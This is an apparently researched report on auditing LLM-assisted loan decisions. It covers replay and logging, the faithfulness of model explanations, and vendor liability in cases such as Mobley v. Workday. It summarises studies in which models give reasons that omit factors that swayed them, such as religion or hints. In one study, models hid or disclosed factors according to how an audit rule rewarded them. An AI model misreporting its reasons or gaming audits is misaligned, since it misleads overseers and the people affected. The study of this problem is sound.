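- When the software couldn't find a permitted decision in the LLM's text, it stored the last option on the list, "investigate" or "quarantine". The log doesn't distinguish these defaults from decisions the LLM made.
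- The log gave Claude's temperature as 0, although the software had never sent that setting to Anthropic.
- For cases where the decision changed between runs, the software rewrote the log and left the lists of tool results empty.

If an LLM's memo on a loan application ended mid-sentence and the software stored "refuse" by default, the log would show a recommendation that the LLM never made. A replay might fail in the same way and store "refuse" again, which an auditor could easily mistake for confirmation. The lender can prevent this by keeping the LLM's raw text and recording the failure instead of a default recommendation.

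An agent can also repeat a decision without reaching it the same way. On the faulty-data task, Claude Sonnet 4's recorded decision was the same in all three runs for 84 per cent of cases, but its sequence of tool calls was the same for only 26 per cent. In one case, involving a negative trade price, the log records "quarantine" in all three runs but a call to alert a human in only one. Because "quarantine" was the default, the log doesn't establish that Claude chose it.

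The number of runs affects such figures. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that returns one label 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. Three independent runs all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73 per cent. Eight runs of the same system all agree with probability of about 43 per cent.

Newer models show the same pattern. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 cases, and could compare 570 of the 600 runs. Agreement was 94 to 95 per cent for decisions, but 45 to 52 per cent for full sequences of tool calls, including their inputs and results. In one case, Claude used the same tools in the same order and reached the same decision in all three runs. But in one run its search for past cases used a different phrase and found nothing, while in the other two it found a summary of 50 earlier cases.

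Khatchadourian then tested whether agreement between runs would reveal missing entries. He deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from the records of 48 runs. Agreement stayed perfect because each record was missing the same entries. A check for required tools detected the loss in half of the records. A comparison with a second record, made as each tool finished, detected it in all 48. The lender could similarly compare the product's log with the document store's list of the pages it sent.

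### Making every stage repeatable

Replaying the loan refusal would mean rerunning both the LLM and the software that turned the bank statements into text and selected what the LLM would see. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested whether a whole chain of this kind can be repeatable. Suzuki's system reads documents about medical devices and judges whether they satisfy a given requirement. It gives a label, a reason and quoted evidence for each assessment.

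He first sent 70 prompts to fourteen commercial deployments, five times on each of two days. The deployments were seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each reached by two routes. None returned the same output every time, and twelve changed at least one label. In one example, five runs on the same day produced all three possible labels, with "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied" appearing once each and "Cannot determine" three times. The first two runs quoted different studies from the same document.

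Temperature 0 was mostly unavailable. Eight deployments rejected the setting and the four from Google accepted but ignored it, so a lender using one of these models could not truthfully log "temperature 0" in the record of the refusal. Testing on a single day could also mislead, because Google's gemini-3.8-flash gave each prompt the same label in all five of a day's runs, but a few labels changed overnight with no change in the model's name.

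Suzuki then built his own system around Gemma 4 31B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and made each stage independent of batch size. He processed 337 public documents to produce 776 assessments. He repeated the work after interruptions, in different orders, with up to sixteen items at once, on another day and on another machine with the same type of GPU. The output of every stage matched byte for byte. In a separate test, he sent the 70 prompts to the same model from eight senders at once. With the batch-independent mode on, none of the 350 outputs varied, but with it off, the output varied on 58 prompts and the label on 5. The mode lengthened the run by 18 per cent.

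The result holds for one type of GPU and one set of engine settings. On a different type of GPU, 34 of the 776 labels changed. In 30 of those cases, the LLM had received an identical prompt.

Suzuki works for the company that sells the system and has applied for a patent on it, and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the result. He didn't measure how often the assessments are right, and he notes that a system can reproduce a wrong one exactly. The lender's product, for example, could give the same "gambling debt" explanation word for word for ten years, even if the payment was for something else.

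### Replay, record or reconstruction

Khatchadourian and Franco call reproducibility "non-negotiable" for credit assessments. Suzuki proposes byte-for-byte repeatability only as an engineering condition for auditing, and says it is neither a legal requirement nor sufficient to validate a system. His best argument is that if a product is exactly repeatable and the lender updates the system prompt, any difference in the results must come from the update. The lender could rerun last year's applications and list every one whose outcome changes, which it couldn't do from an archive of old memos.

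But this condition would rule out all fourteen commercial deployments he tested. It would also be hard to keep meeting, because providers retire hosted models on a few months' notice, while makers of medical devices must keep their technical documentation for at least ten years. Suzuki recommends archiving the weights, software and drivers with the records, but an organisation can do this only for a model it runs itself. Even then, exact replay is possible only while a suitable GPU still works.

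Repeatability can also hide uncertainty. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic output on the grounds that variation in a model's answers is valuable. If 100 ordinary runs on the applicant's file gave 55 refusals and 45 approvals, she could argue that the lender's decision was close to random. An exactly repeatable system would give the same refusal all 100 times. Suzuki responds, correctly, that the settings can still be varied deliberately to measure uncertainty, but this helps only if someone does it.

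There is a good case that a complete record is enough. A court wants to know what the lender did on 14 March, and a replay could neither undo the applicant's refusal nor show that the gambling debt was real. California's SB 524 takes this approach, requiring police to keep the first AI draft but not to regenerate it. Replay itself depends on good records, as the QuantHarness test showed.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose a third approach, which is to let the LLM's work vary but control the point at which its result takes effect. Before the run, the organisation sets the conditions a result must meet. Afterwards it keeps the starting state, the steps taken, the results of the checks and the accepted outcome, along with the prompt, model version and settings. An auditor can then reconstruct why the organisation accepted the result without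 regenerating the text.

Their example is an AI agent that adds a check on bank account numbers to a payment program. In two runs, the agent writes different code that passes every test, and either version is acceptable. In a third, it uses a software library that isn't on the approved list, so the process rejects the code. They admit that the process can't enforce a condition nobody thought to include. For instance, the tests don't settle whether the program should accept account numbers in lower-case letters. They have not tried the design in practice.

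The idea fits loans less well than code. Two programs that pass the same tests can be interchangeable, but a lender's checks might pass both a refusal and an approval of the same application. Mandl and colleagues accept that another run may give a different admissible result, and suggest comparing several runs or adding human review where the stakes are high. Their approach would help the applicant most if one of the conditions required a person to confirm what any disputed payment was for.

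| Approach | What the applicant would gain | What she would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Evidence that the recorded inputs and software do produce the memo, and a way to test a corrected input | Evidence that the memo is true, and any replay once the model or hardware is gone |
| Complete record | The gambling claim, the missing page and the officer's 21-second review | An answer to what a correct reading would have led to |
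| Reconstruction of the accepted step | The conditions the lender set in advance, and whether the refusal met them | Protection from errors that no condition covers |

The complete record should come first. The applicant can dispute the gambling claim as soon as she reads it, and the other two approaches need most of the same records.

### What the law asks for

None of the laws that would govern the loan refusal requires exact replay. The record-keeping rules in Regulation B, Colorado's SB 26-189 and Article 12 of the EU AI Act don't mention it. The EU AI Act does require high-risk systems to be consistently accurate and robust, but a system can be consistently accurate without producing the same wording each time.

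Khatchadourian and Franco write that audit requirements "mandate reproducibility", but the guidance they quote calls for things such as "consistent and traceable decision-making" and proper documentation. They also cite SR 11-7, which US regulators have since replaced. The closest rule to a replay requirement that Suzuki found is Annex 22, a 2025 draft of EU manufacturing rules for medicines. It would allow only "models with a deterministic output" and would keep LLMs out of critical uses. The draft was not final in October 2026, and its drafters have discussed allowing generative models.

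European data-protection law may give the lender a reason to rerun the case, though not to reproduce it exactly. The lender could give the what-if explanation suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* by running the applicant's file 100 times as it stood and 100 times with the transfer correctly labelled. If the LLM recommended refusal 90 times in the first set and 8 times in the second, the label clearly affected the recommendation. One run of each would be weaker evidence, even on an exactly repeatable system, because any small change to the input can change the result when the decision is close. The lender should run this comparison when it refuses the loan, since the provider may have retired the model by the time the applicant asks for an explanation.

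## Can a model's stated reasons serve as legal reasons?

The LLM's memo gives one reason for refusing the loan, an €800 transfer that supposedly repaid a gambling debt. The lender could copy this into the refusal letter, which would then read much like one from a careful loan officer. But an LLM can write a sensible reason that had little to do with its recommendation. Experiments have found this often enough that the memo isn't proof of why the product recommended refusal. The applicant, the lender or a court can still treat the memo's reason as a claim to test.

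### Plausible, correct or faithful

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the output. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer, and that a convincing one can hide what really influenced the model. For the loan memo, the possibilities look like this:

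| What the transfer was | What led to the recommendation | The memo's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling debt | The gambling label | Correct and faithful |
| Repayment to a friend | The gambling label | Faithful but incorrect |
| Gambling debt | The applicant's imperfect English | Correct but unfaithful |
| Repayment to a friend | The applicant's imperfect English | Incorrect and unfaithful |

The memo has the same wording in every row, so it is equally plausible in all of them.

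Under European data-protection law, the applicant can have the gambling claim corrected if it is false, whether or not it influenced anyone. A US adverse-action notice and the explanation owed under the GDPR must be faithful, because both concern the factors the lender actually used. If her English counted against her, she may also have a discrimination claim, but she would not learn of it from the memo.

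### What models leave out

Nobody can read a model's reasons directly, so researchers change something in the prompt and check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the change. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer. These features swayed the models' answers, but the explanations almost never mentioned them.

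Developers have since built reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size.

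These percentages are approximate. Young reports that three ways of judging whether a text acknowledged the hint gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

A keyword search of Young's data found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. A lender that keeps only the memo could therefore lose most of the evidence that something else had influenced the result. That is a good reason to keep the working for decisions about people, though Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their records.

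Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to the loan case in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They had seven LLMs act as loan officers on up to 2,500 synthetic applications, each in two versions that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion. They called a factor an unverbalized bias if it had a statistically significant effect on approvals and the LLM cited it in at most 30 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed.

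In one pair of applications, the finances were identical and only a sentence about religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, stating that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across the whole test, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed.

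Sex, ethnicity, command of English and formality of tone also shifted approvals by 1.5 to 6 points in some models. The shifts in this test favoured women and minorities, but US lending law generally forbids lenders from weighing sex or religion for or against an applicant. Either of the two explanations about debt would look acceptable in a letter, so only someone who saw both would notice the problem.

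The test has weaknesses. An edit meant to change one thing can change another, and Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42 per cent of their candidate factors for that reason. The seven models are also older than those a lender would buy today, and the lender can't simply look up a figure for a newer one. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports results from a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results in different forms, and Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically in its safety reports.

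### Naming a legal rule without depending on it

Legal reasons usually name an authority, such as a statute, a treaty article or an earlier case. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether a model's verdict depends on the authority it names. They kept the facts of each case the same, replaced the authority with an unrelated one and checked whether the verdict changed.

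Suppose prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. A model should probably find a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but not of Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment. If the model is asked about each article separately and finds a violation both times, it may be citing the article it was asked about without using it to reach its answer.

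Sadhu and colleagues ran seven models with downloadable weights and 8 to 70 billion parameters, though not every model on every task. They instructed the models to name the authority they relied on, and the models named the correct one in 66.7 to 100 per cent of outputs. Verdicts changed much less consistently:

| Benchmark | What the model decides | What the researchers swapped | Verdict changed (% of cases) | Verdict changed where the correct answers differed (%) |
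|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | Whether a state violated the Convention | The article | 31.0–65.5 | 21.4–53.3 |
| SCOTUS | Whether a US Supreme Court opinion belongs to a given area of law | The area of law | 30.0–76.7 | 33.3–66.7 |
| ContractNLI | Whether a confidentiality agreement contains a given obligation | The obligation | 43.3–50.0 | 50.0–66.7 |
| CaseHOLD | Which of five legal rulings fits an excerpt | The name of the cited case | 0–21.7 | Not tested |

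An unchanged verdict can be correct. If the prison had neither opened letters nor mistreated anyone, the right answer would be "no violation" under both articles. Sadhu and colleagues therefore repeated the test on cases where the correct answers differed, such as those where the court had found a violation of only one of the two articles. A model that applied each article correctly would change its verdict every time, but none came close. The rate of changed verdicts rose for all six models on the contract task and for three of five models on each court task.

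These low rates partly reflect ordinary mistakes, because a model can actually apply a rule and still reach the wrong verdict. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time on each question and its errors are independent, its verdict will change in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent, of these cases. On the contract task the models were right 57.7 to 76.7 per cent of the time, which by the same formula predicts changes in 51 to 64 per cent of cases. The measured range was 50 to 66.7 per cent, so ordinary error could explain the whole shortfall. Ordinary error can't easily explain the results for the court cases. Qwen3-8B was right on 88.9 per cent of the human rights questions, which predicts changes in about 80 per cent of cases, but its verdict changed in only 48.1 per cent.

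The CaseHOLD result is the lowest but also the easiest to excuse. Sadhu and colleagues changed only the name of the cited case, to "Doe v. Roe", and a good lawyer might also pick the right ruling from the rest of the excerpt without the name.

Some verdicts changed for no legal reason. Rewording the question while keeping the same article and facts changed 13.8 to 23.3 per cent of verdicts in the human rights cases. For two of five models, replacing the article with a made-up one changed more verdicts than replacing it with a real one.

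Sadhu and colleagues also used each model's internal state to track which verdict it was leaning toward after every sentence. The models always named the authority before their verdict settled. This is weak evidence that the authority mattered, because the models usually restated it in their opening sentence, before the first measurement.

Each comparison used about thirty cases, so the figures are rough. Qwen3-8B's 33.3 per cent on the first pair of articles has a confidence interval of roughly 15 to 52 per cent. None of the models is a leading commercial one. Size didn't reliably predict a model's rate within the range tested. The 70-billion-parameter model had the highest rate on the Supreme Court task but an average one on the human rights task. A model trained specifically for legal reasoning didn't do better than the others overall. An auditor can still draw the narrow but useful conclusion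 that a correct citation in a memo is poor evidence that the recommendation depended on the cited rule.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable result with a different test. They reason that a faithful explanation of one decision should help an observer predict the model's decisions on similar cases. If an LLM diagnoses heart disease and cites the patient's age, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms.

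For each case, a second LLM saw the first model's answer and predicted what it would decide about a similar person who differed in at most two respects. It predicted once without the first model's explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, the score is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

This score is the share of errors that the explanation removed. An explanation that raised accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent would score 33 per cent, because errors fell from 30 to 20 per cent.

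Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, employment, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped the five predicting LLMs on average, with scores between 11 and 36.5 per cent. But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five got the next case wrong after reading them. The rate was about 15 per cent for the smallest models and 7 per cent for the leading ones.

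GPT-5.2 gave a misleading reason in one case, where it had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

An explanation can also help prediction even if it contains no information about the model that wrote it. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Scores fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points, from a little over 30 per cent, so any competent explanation of the answer would have provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining advantage is real, and they interpret it as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own workings.

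These results are compatible with the omissions in the loan test. A memo that cites debt and income may predict most decisions well because those factors decide most of them, but still leave out religion in the few cases where it changed the result. Mayne and colleagues found no sign that explanations of income predictions were especially misleading about race, sex or age. But they also warn that their score is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. The applicant has a similar difficulty, since she has only one letter and can't tell whether it is misleading.

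### A true reason that gives bad advice

Even a correct and faithful reason can leave a person no better off. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studies recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision. In its example, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. An LLM correctly explains that the assets are too high. The family brings them under the limit and reapplies, but is refused again because of the home.

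Arunkumar shows that when a refusal has several sufficient reasons, changing the facts behind one of them can reverse the refusal only if every other reason also rests on at least one of those facts. The family's two reasons share no facts, so changing the facts behind only one would not reverse the refusal.

In the loan case, correcting the gambling claim may or may not change the outcome. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who has recently repaid a gambling debt, and also anyone whose monthly debts exceed 35 per cent of income. The product's calculator recorded debts of €1,150 and income of €2,900, or 40 per cent. If the €1,150 includes the €800 transfer, both reasons for refusal depend on that transfer. Once the applicant proves that she was repaying a friend for a one-off expense, her monthly debts fall to €350, or 12 per cent of income, and neither reason applies. If the €1,150 consists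 of other debts, she could disprove the gambling claim and still be refused a second time because of her debt ratio.

Arunkumar tested 20 LLMs on seven sets of rules. Four governed access to computer systems, and three governed US food assistance, public housing and student aid. The LLMs received the rules and the decision, and only had to explain the decision. Where several reasons applied, leading commercial models cited enough of them that changing those would change the decision in 92 to 99 per cent of cases. For models of 8 to 21 billion parameters, the figure was 23 to 70 per cent. The figures fell for every group as the number of reasons grew, to an average of 84 per cent for the leading models when there were four or more.

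LLM judges rated 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but these ratings hardly distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. When Arunkumar asked the strongest judge whether acting on the explanation would work, it ranked a useful explanation above a useless one 97 per cent of the time. An auditor of refusal letters should therefore check whether acting on the stated reasons would work, as well as whether they are true.

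These figures are generous to the models, because Arunkumar gives credit if any change to the cited facts would work, even one the explanation does not suggest. When he applied the changes proposed in explanations addressed to the applicant, they worked in 8 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

Asking for every rule behind the refusal raised scores by 14 to 61 points for all 14 models that had much room to improve. However, the official commentary from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, advises lenders that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. That is sensible for a credit score with dozens of small factors, but an applicant with five reasons for refusal, each disqualifying by itself, needs to know all five, or at least that the list is incomplete.

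### Judges also leave things out

It may be unfair to expect more of a model's stated reasons than of a person's. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. They varied the precedent and whether the defendant was remorseful or contemptuous of the court. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's character.

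This looks much like the loan test, with a legal authority in the text and an unstated factor behind the result. But only 31 judges took part, and remorse might bear on a defendant's intent. Later studies are mixed. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) tested 299 judges from seven countries and barely detected an effect of precedent, which it estimated to be smaller than the effect of legally irrelevant traits. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found at best weak evidence that the law mattered and no evidence that sympathy did.

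LLMs may follow the law more closely than judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal 100 times, 25 times for each combination of precedent and defendant. It usually followed the precedent, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) finds that in an accident case, GPT followed the law at least as often as judges did, and that sympathy did not sway either of them.

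These experiments answer only part of the question. A hundred runs of one model show how consistent that model is, while the 31 judges were separate decision-makers, as Posner and Saran acknowledge. The experiments also tested only one irrelevant factor, a general's remorse, and a model that ignores it can still respond to another, such as a loan applicant's religion.

The law accepts judges' reasons even if judges rationalise too, partly because a judgment mainly has to justify a result. An appeal court can read the precedent and decide whether it supports the outcome, without knowing what moved the judge. Katz and Zamir, in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, add that lawyers expect writing reasons, and the accountability that follows, to make judges deliberate more and keep closer to the law. An LLM's reasons can justify a result as well as a judge's can, because anyone can check whether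 a cited rule supports a conclusion. But the expected gains in deliberation and adherence to the law depend on having an author who can face consequences.

A refusal letter serves a different purpose because it makes a factual claim about why the lender refused the loan. If the letter says the reason was a gambling debt, the fact that another reason would also have justified refusal doesn't make that claim true. The comparison with judges therefore does more to defend LLM-written opinions than to defend a lender that copies an LLM's memo into its letters.

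### Questioning a person, rerunning a model

Lawyers often reply that a human official can at least be cross-examined. Cross-examination worked well in the humanities grants case because the witnesses had been present, remembered something and risked a penalty for lying. If a lawyer asks an LLM months later why it recommended refusal, it has no memory of the original case and generates a new answer from whatever the lawyer gives it.

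Cross-examination is better at establishing what people did than what influenced them. A lawyer could get the loan officer to admit that he never opened the bank statements, but she would have much more trouble showing that he disliked the applicant's accent, since he might sincerely deny it. And if he only accepted the memo, he can't explain how the LLM produced it.

An LLM's stated reasons are easier to test than a judge's because a lender can rerun the same LLM on the same file with one fact changed, as in the what-if test of the transfer's label. A judge can't forget a case and decide it afresh with a different defendant, which is why the researchers needed groups of judges. The lender needs many runs because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues caution, even a comma can change a model's output.

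The auditor still has to choose which facts to change. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that concentrating on the factors a model reports as important can reward the model for underreporting them. Suppose an auditor who has time to check only some factors chooses them this way and deducts points for inaccuracy. A factor changes the outcome half the time, and the model accurately reports 50 per cent. The auditor's three reruns can only give 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent, so the model always loses points. If it had reported zero, the auditor would not have checked that factor and the model would have lost none.

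When Zhang and colleagues explained such payoffs to five commercial LLMs, the models switched between hiding factors and reporting them truthfully almost exactly as the rules rewarded. The remedy is to choose some of the factors to check without regard to what the model reports. A model in an ordinary loan product isn't scored on its reports, but the firm that sells it has a similar incentive. If a regulator examined only the factors the firm disclosed, the firm could reduce scrutiny by disclosing fewer.

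### Letting the rules supply the reasons

The lender could also stop relying on the LLM's account. The LLM would read the statements and extract facts, ordinary software would apply the lender's written rules, and the letter would list every rule that led to refusal. The reasons would be faithful to how the rules were applied, because the software that applied them also produced the reasons. Arunkumar recommends building explanations this way. When he gave three small models the complete list of reasons and asked them only to put it into words, 95 per cent of the explanations offered usable recourse.

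The same applies if the lender uses a statistical credit score and asks an LLM to explain it. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) finds that LLMs are generally poor at guessing which factors most affected such a model's output unless they are given the ranking. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that a fluent credit explanation with no basis in the score is dangerous because it can be more persuasive than the correct one.

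This design suits criteria such as a ceiling on debt, but no simple rule can decide whether a research project deserves a grant. It also only moves the LLM's mistake to an earlier step. The applicant would still be refused under a perfectly applied rule against gambling debts if the LLM had mislabelled her transfer. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that a person evaluate a model's explanation as an argument, which here means comparing the label with the bank statements.

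Before putting the gambling debt in its letter, the lender could test the reason like this:

| Question | Check | Result that would count against the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | Compare it with the bank statements and ask the applicant | The payee was a friend |
| Did it affect the recommendation? | Rerun the file many times with only the label changed | The LLM recommends refusal about as often as before |
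| Would correcting it help her? | Apply every lending rule to the corrected file | Another rule still requires refusal |
| Did something unstated matter? | Run pairs of applications that differ only in English, sex or religion | Approval rates differ |

The last check covers the product as a whole, so the lender or the software firm can run it before any customer applies. The other checks concern this applicant, and checking the bank statements would take an officer a few minutes. If the lender can't tell whether the gambling label affected the recommendation, it shouldn't give the label as its reason for refusing. An officer should decide the application again from the bank statements and sign a letter with reasons he is prepared to defend.

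## Who is liable, and who gets to see the evidence?

If the loan officer signs a refusal that turns out to be unlawful, the applicant would normally sue the lender and might also sue the firm that built the software. Either claim would depend on evidence those companies hold. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit over automated hiring, a court has let the vendor withhold its own bias tests.

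### Four parties and their contracts

The lender is the easiest of the four to sue. It made the decision, and Regulation B requires it to give the applicant specific reasons no matter who wrote the software. The officer is rarely worth suing, since he has less money than his employer and some laws exclude people in his position from liability. Professionals are at greater risk, and a doctor who follows an LLM's bad advice can be sued personally for malpractice.

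The software firm's liability is less certain. Regulation B defines a creditor as anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business. The applicant could argue that this includes a firm whose product recommends refusals, and the firm would answer that it only sells software. She would struggle to show that the LLM's provider owed her a duty, because it never dealt with her and may not know that anyone uses its model for loans.

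These companies usually divide the risk by contract. The software firm might promise to reimburse the lender for any damages, or the lender might accept all responsibility for decisions. Lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, advise employers to check their contracts with AI vendors for terms on warranties, reimbursement and the right to audit. These contracts settle which company ends up paying, but they can't remove the applicant's claim, because she never signed them. A customer who did sign is worse off; JPMorgan, for example, leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade article.

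A company also can't disown what its software tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the idea, much as Judge McMahon later did in the humanities grants case, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't establish which technology the chatbot used, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about that. Moffatt could prove what the chatbot had said with a screenshot, but the loan applicant has no copy of the LLM's memo because only the officer saw it.

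### Suing the vendor instead of the employer

In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring platform, and that every application failed. He sent one at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection within the hour. The case concerns hiring software in general, and the rulings so far don't depend on whether any of the tools contains an LLM.

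Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the federal laws on job discrimination didn't apply to it. Those laws govern employers, but they define an employer to include "any agent of" one. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be such an agent if employers have delegated to it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

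Lin reasoned that liability depends on which function the employer handed over, regardless of whether a person or a program performs it. She cited an older case about a company that ran an employer's retirement benefits and used life-expectancy tables that gave men higher payments. A court held that company liable as an agent. Lin observed that, under Workday's argument, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

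She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and sells it to employers who don't know. The lawyer accepted that an employer could not be sued for intentional discrimination unless it knew. It therefore seemed that, without liability for agents, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

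The theory has limits. Lin distinguished software that takes part in decisions from software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way". She rejected Mobley's alternative claim that Workday was an employment agency, because he hadn't shown that it finds workers for employers. She also left in place an appeals court's rule that individual supervisors are not personally liable under federal laws on race and age discrimination at work. That court had reasoned that Congress exempted small employers, so it can't have meant to make individual employees liable, and that an employer who has to pay damages will soon correct the employees responsible. Neither reason applies to a large vendor whose customers don't control its tools.

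By analogy, a loan product that only compared an applicant's debts with the lender's limit would be applying the lender's rule, while one that classifies a transfer as repayment of a gambling debt adds its own judgment. The analogy is imperfect because lending law has its own definition of who is covered.

### From one applicant to 15,000

On 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can choose to join. Workday objected that employers use its features differently and that applicants differ in their qualifications. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that Lin found the applicants had enough in common at this stage because the complaint described one set of tools whose overall effect could be proved with statistics. The firm also stresses that the bar for preliminary certification is low. The judge relies mainly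 on the allegations and examines the evidence more strictly later, when the defendant asks her to break up the group.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, supported Mobley earlier in the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Federal agencies now give low priority to claims based on unequal effects, so private plaintiffs have to prove more of these cases themselves.

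Workday next argued that the federal age-discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants. Lin rejected that too, as HR Dive reported in 2026. On 22 June she ruled on another motion to dismiss (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Workday had argued that it could be liable under California's discrimination law only if its customers were. Lin held that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct. She also let the claims go ahead even though some of the applicants live outside California, because the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state.

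In the same ruling, Lin let one plaintiff argue that the tools infer illness from clues such as medical leave. She removed another plaintiff's new claim of bias against Asian Americans, and a theory that Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the tools on its own applicants. She removed both because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add them, and she did not decide whether either was valid.

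### The bias tests stay closed

To win, the plaintiffs need to show what the tools did to applicants of different ages and races. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided which evidence Workday had to give them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report these outcomes:

| What the plaintiffs wanted | Did Workday have to produce it? | Reason |
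|---|---|---|
| Data from its bias tests | No | Attorney-client privilege |
| Customers' data on their applicants | No | Workday doesn't control it |
| Reports on its own workforce, of the kind made to federal agencies | Yes | Workday uses the same tools, so the reports bear on what it knew about disparities |
| Applicants' names | No ruling needed | The plaintiffs had admitted elsewhere that they didn't need them |

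Attorney-client privilege lets clients keep their communications with lawyers confidential when the purpose is legal advice. The plaintiffs objected that the privilege protects communications, not facts, and that data scientists had written the code. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from a law firm that defends employers, gives the fullest account of why they lost. Workday's lawyers had chosen the data as well as ordered the tests, and those choices could reveal their legal thinking. Workday had also shown that it ran the tests to get legal advice and never submitted the results to a regulator. The privilege covered the data as the lawyers had compiled it, the testing code and the results.

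The plaintiffs then argued that Workday had given up the privilege. Workday had advertised its bias testing in a public fact sheet, shown some test data to an outside auditor and, the plaintiffs alleged, failed to keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024. Beeler rejected the argument because mentioning outside court that the tests existed was not enough to give up the privilege, and Workday had not used their results to defend itself. On 24 June, Lin left the ruling in place and called it "well-reasoned".

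Unlike the other accounts, a PYMNTS summary of an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright states that Workday did have to produce the historical data underlying its audits. The accounts may be referring to different material, since Houston Harbaugh notes that Workday claimed privilege over its lawyers' selection and not over raw applicant data. According to all the accounts, privilege can cover bias-testing material.

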